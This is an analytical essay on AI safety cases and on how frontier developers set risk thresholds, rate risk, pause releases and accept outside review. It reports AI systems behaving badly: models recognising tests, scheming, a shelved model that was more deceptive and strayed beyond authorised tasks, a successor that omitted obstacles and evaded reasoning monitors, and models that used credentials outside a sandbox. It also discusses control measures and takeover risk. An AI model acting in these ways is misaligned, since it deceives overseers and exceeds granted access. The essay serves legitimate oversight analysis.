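Feakins and colleagues, who include specialists in safety engineering and law, think AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without doing enough of the work behind it. Most AI safety cases rest on tests of a finished model that found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only part of the evidence. An AI developer working this way might remove dangerous biology texts from the training data, log known hazards from the start and continue safety checks until it retired the model. Without that work, a company can end up with what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision the company has already made.

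Some of this advice is easy to follow, but several features of AI make the older methods harder to apply. Aviation's methods depend on a written specification, and nobody can write a complete one for a model that answers any question. Russell proposes specifying only the worst behaviour, using red lines such as a model copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers. He would make developers prove that their models won't cross them. A red line is much easier to write than a definition of safety, but proving that a model won't cross it is harder. Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal methods, which prove properties of software mathematically, can handle large general-purpose neural networks.

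Engineers also need to know how a system can fail, and AI developers lack the failure records that nuclear analysts rely on. Koessler and colleagues suggest collecting data on near misses and small harms. This would reveal common problems, such as models exceeding their permissions, and might give early warning of larger ones. But it would not reveal dangers that appear only in models far more capable than today's.

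Unlike a hydraulic pump, a model may recognise a test and behave better during it, in which case a million clean tests would be weak evidence about real use. Auditors at AAL-2 would look for this by examining the model's internal workings, and developers can also monitor real use. Developers can also assume that the model is hostile and show that the surrounding safeguards would contain it anyway. That argument doesn't require knowing the model's aims, but it becomes harder to make as the model gets better at finding holes in the safeguards.

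People will attack the safeguards too. Three pumps that fail independently are much safer than one, but an attacker who gets past one filter can look for a way past the next, and can publish the result. Clymer and colleagues deal with this by measuring how much time attackers need instead of how often a part breaks, and by keeping the red team at work after release. This is the best adaptation of the older methods so far. It works for attackers whose skill and resources the developer can match, and a developer can much more plausibly match a lone novice than a foreign intelligence agency.

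AI systems also change faster than certified aircraft. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. A developer that updates its model every month would then need nearly continuous auditing. If AI systems began redesigning their successors within days, auditors would have to rely on AI to keep up, and would need evidence that the auditing AI was trustworthy.

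The size of the possible loss causes a further difficulty. Safety engineers usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity, and Feakins and colleagues point out that if existential catastrophe counts as infinitely bad, even a negligible chance of it is intolerable. They suggest using Britain's "as low as reasonably practicable" standard, but this works only if a regulator puts a finite value on the loss, because no precaution could be grossly disproportionate to an infinite one. Jones valued lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in a million at $3.3 billion. With a disproportion factor of ten, a developer would have to take a precaution that achieved this unless it cost more than $33 billion.

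The older methods are still useful despite these difficulties. A hazard log, an independent reviewer and a clear argument would improve a developer's decisions even if nobody trusted any of the probabilities. The final risk estimate, which a risk ceiling depends on, transfers least well to frontier AI.

### The state of numerical risk estimates

Feakins and colleagues report that the vast majority of AI safety case analyses are qualitative. The ceiling would require numerical estimates of the risk. METR, which tests frontier models and has had employee-level access at Anthropic, published a risk report on frontier developers that contains no such estimates, as the AI Futures Project notes.

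Some published numbers look like risk estimates but measure something else. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research that reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent in tests. A developer can use that result in a safety case, but to turn it into a probability of catastrophe, an assessor would also have to know how often a scheming model gets an opportunity to do serious damage, whether anyone would stop it, and whether the model behaves the same way outside the tests.

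Misuse is easier to model than loss of control, because analysts can break an attack into familiar steps and study people who attempt them. For takeover, assessors would have to rely mostly on judgement, and their estimates could differ widely. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1, 1 and 5 percent. The ordinary average is 2 percent, so the company fails. The median is exactly 1 percent. The geometric mean, which forecasters often prefer for small probabilities, is 0.8 percent, so the company passes. The government's choice of formula, or of a single assessor, could decide whether the company has to withdraw a model.

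Eighteen months without a takeover would do little to show which assessor was right. A company would have a 98 percent chance of getting through that period if its true risk were 0.1 percent a month, an 83 percent chance if it were 1 percent, and a 40 percent chance if it were 5 percent.

Assessors could be tested on more common events. Before each month, they could predict how many times a company's models would try to get around their monitors, or how many days a new safeguard would withstand a red team. Regulators could then give more weight to those who predicted well. A good record on small incidents wouldn't prove that someone could estimate the chance of a takeover, but a bad one would be a strong reason for regulators not to use that person's estimate to decide whether a company may continue.

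## How developers decide that a model is safe enough

No government enforces a limit on the risk from frontier AI, so each developer decides whether its model is safe enough. Most leading developers rely on capability thresholds, the levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but lets them choose the thresholds and safeguards.

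A threshold only determines when a company must take more care. Companies decide separately how much risk may remain afterwards, and they usually express that limit in words rather than numbers.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective 8 July 2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks every frontier developer should be able to show.

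| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What every developer should show |
|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep filters, access controls and security at least as strong as they are now | Individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| A model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend the same protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | The same, even for well-funded attackers who steal the model |
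| People rely heavily on models that could plausibly commit sabotage | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Models won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Models can replace all the company's researchers, or AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Log and analyse all critical development work, attempt ambitious security projects, get outside review | Even top states and the company's own chief executive couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe, and the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

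Doubling the pace means making as much progress in one year as the old pace would bring in two. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Automation must plausibly account for much of the change, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

In the last column, Anthropic asks for a strong argument, much like a safety case. Earlier versions listed the controls that future models would need, but the company found such lists too rigid. It admits that one company's idea of a good argument may differ greatly from another's.

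Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission.

### When rivals don't match the safeguards

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force until February 2026, allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place. If the company couldn't put them in place immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

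Version 3.0 dropped the promise to do this regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still recommends the stricter standards to the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Under the policy, Anthropic promises delay in two situations, both involving models past the fourth threshold. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Anthropic doesn't promise delay if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, though it says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

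Anthropic could then justify going ahead by pointing to its marginal risk, meaning the risk its models add to what rivals already impose. Suppose three companies each create a 1 percent risk of catastrophe a month. If one stops, the total falls only from about 3 percent to 2 percent. Each can truthfully argue that most of the danger would remain without it, so all three may continue, even if all would prefer that everyone stopped. The policy does require Anthropic to acknowledge significant absolute risks, and the board and the Trust must approve any Risk Report in which marginal risk plays a major role.

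Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI is less critical in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points are fair, because the new policy is probably a better description of what Anthropic would do under pressure, but it is a worse standard for judging the company. Under the old policy, outsiders could at least ask whether the promised safeguards were in place.

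OpenAI has a narrower clause in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Either company can therefore lower its standard because a rival was careless, but OpenAI must announce the change beforehand.

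### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model reaches the High level in any of these areas, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing it. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. An internal group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide.

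In September 2026 OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at the Critical level for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI had announced tighter security for research, more monitoring of models' written reasoning and more alignment work. It said it was responding to early evidence about Astra and to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

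Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent. A capability threshold can therefore lead a developer to devote a lot of compute to safety without anyone setting a quota. If the overhead applied to a quarter of OpenAI's compute, it would use 5 percent of the total, which is the safety floor that the AI Futures Project proposed as a first step.

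OpenAI is also rewriting its rules just as its models reach the top of the scale, and there is a dispute over who applies those rules. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

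The decision is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a release for safety. It also shows a limit of capability thresholds. OpenAI had designated the original Astra as Critical and prepared it for release with stronger safeguards. GPT-6.1 Astra's problem was its behavior, which a test of ability alone wouldn't have caught.

The resulting delay was perhaps a month or two, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing releases. In its announcement, OpenAI reported that the new model did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file. Its system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, also reports that it showed more signs of recognising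 tests and was sometimes better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

These results suggest that a new model passes if it behaves about as well as the one customers already have. That standard is easy to apply, but it lets total harm grow. If a new model and its predecessor both act improperly in 1 task out of 10,000, but people give the new one ten times as many tasks, there will be ten times as many improper actions. More capable models can also do more damage with each improper action.

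### What "low" means for Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. Help Net Security reported on tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to confine the model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Mythos 5.

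That is a large improvement on Mythos 5, but Anthropic had also rated the earlier model's risk "low". The misalignment assessment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, centred on Mythos 5 and one other model. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the rating rose from "very low" to "low". The same rating has therefore covered two models whose results on this test differ by a factor of more than 12. Anthropic could defend this, because risk also depends on what a model can reach and how closely people watch it. But a reader who sees only the rating can't tell that the models behaved so differently.

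The Responsible Scaling Policy does not define "low" as a probability. Much of the August report's argument also consists of verbal ratings. It rates severe, hidden misalignment throughout a model as "very unlikely" and safeguards as "somewhat likely" to prevent a resulting catastrophe. If "very unlikely" means 1 percent and "somewhat likely" means 70 percent, the chance that such a flaw exists and the safeguards fail to contain it is 0.3 percent. If the words mean 5 percent and 55 percent, the chance is about 2.3 percent, more than seven times as high. Two directors could approve the same report with one assuming the lower figure and the other the higher.

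A developer could publish its risk estimate as a range over a stated period, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50 over six months. Companies can reasonably object that a single figure such as "0.3 percent" would suggest a precision nobody has. By giving a range, the developer would admit how little it knows, and the public could decide whether the upper end was acceptable.

Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that a pre-release version considered this possibility in 96 percent of cases in an alignment evaluation. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the 3.1 percent figure is an underestimate.

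### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. METR saw a private version that was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in that version and called a figure above 2 plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

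The policy's threshold is 2, but the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR published a broader study of the acceleration on the same day. Its team had spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

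The estimate is very uncertain. The main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered it to 1.4. The team also relied on evidence that the public can't see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the team found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, conceded that this made the work harder to check.

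The redactions have a serious purpose, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research could increase the risk that METR was measuring. But a regulator or another evaluator could examine the evidence in confidence. Unless one does, the public has to rely on METR's judgement without verification, though this is still better than relying on Anthropic's.

The day after METR published, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study. Anthropic had written in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on expected progress rather than what it had observed from current models.

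Crossing the policy's most serious threshold did not oblige Anthropic to slow down. It made outside review compulsory for any significantly redacted Risk Report on models past that threshold, and it triggered Anthropic's promises about competitors. Those promises require delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its relevant rivals are demonstrably careful.

### What a waiting period buys

Twenty days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive outlined a law that would require developers to wait before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones (Amodei, 2026). The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it. Amodei wants to prevent a loop in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear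 reactor.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. During those two weeks, it can still use the new model for safety and security work (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*).

The days give people time to examine the model before it influences its successors. METR's study of acceleration took 11 weeks, which is between 60 and 90 days. Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a Risk Report. A company's staff can do a lot of testing in 14 days, but outsiders would struggle to finish a serious review and persuade anyone to act on it in that time.

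A waiting period could also delay the most dangerous systems. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. The 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and the 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are small because researchers keep using the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind. If they worked 80 percent as fast with the older model, a 60-day wait would set them back only 12 days. In September Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk; by this estimate, the 60-day wait would add about a third of a year.

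Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reaches a similar verdict by arithmetic. If six more generations of Claude lead to a system that nobody can stop, and no progress happens during the waits, waiting 14 days each time delays that system by 84 days. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should delay doing so unconditionally, whatever its competitors do.

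Amodei replies that Anthropic can reduce the danger more by staying near the front and drawing others towards better practices. He calls the 14 days a small first step and may lengthen them. The company has also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei says no incident prompted this. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic used the time to move people to security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security issues. Parekh says dozens of technical staff have left capability teams for safety and security work and over 100 more are moving.

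Those details are better evidence of care than the number of days a company waits, because it can wait without doing anything useful. Even so, a count of 18,000 is little indication of how serious the issues were, and an attacker may need only one that the company missed.

A waiting period would be fairly easy to audit if evaluators knew when each model finished training and could see what it did next. Deciding which models trigger the wait would be harder. A developer could improve its models in steps too small to count as "significantly greater capabilities" and use each new model immediately. It could also label some capability research as safety work, as it could under a compute floor. An agency would have to add up the small steps and inspect how the developer's staff used the model.

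### Companies that mark their own test

A developer that writes its own thresholds can also revise them. Anthropic changed its definition of automated research in April 2026 and again on 8 July, about five weeks before the August report. The July change made clear that the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady, even if it would be much slower without AI. Anthropic wanted to capture the start of runaway improvement and had found this hard to define, but it revised the threshold while its own models were nearing it.

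Developers also miss mistakes when they assess themselves. METR (2026) reviewed the February Risk Report's section on automated research and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR called the report's evidence inadequate and agreed that the risk was very low only because of other evidence. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier, and the finding worsened its past rating for chemical and biological weapons.

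Outside reviewers are the main answer to this criticism, and the terms they work under are improving. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section of the August report using only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its alignment, safeguards and monitoring on site, with rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

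These arrangements make it harder for a company to deceive itself or the public, but the evaluators can't stop a release, and the company decides much of what they may publish. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review, but Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it hadn't done so for the August report.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Governments, rather than developers, could judge whether a model is safe enough, but the leading developers are helping to write the rules. Amodei's November plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

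One version of the charge, that costly rules keep small competitors out, doesn't fit Anthropic's published proposal well. The proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. A $5 million annual audit would cost a company above the revenue threshold at most 1 percent of its revenue. The waiting period would also hurt the leading company most, because a rival two months behind could catch up while the leader waited to use its new model.

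The plan's last principle is more likely to entrench established companies. It would block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety and security. A newcomer might have a capable model but lack the safety staff and secure data centres of an established company. The rule would then protect established companies from competition as well as protecting the public. Governments could reduce that advantage without lowering the standard by giving newcomers access to shared testing facilities.

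Safety advocates make the opposite complaint, that companies will write rules too weak to restrain them. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that, under the bill, evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

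The November plan is stricter than the October bill. According to Parekh's second post on the essay, Amodei wants the government or licensed third parties to test models, and wants federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas. An agency could stop a training run through a defined administrative process, even without an imminent risk. A regulator that was unsure whether a model was safe could make the company wait, whereas the October bill would have required it to let the company continue.
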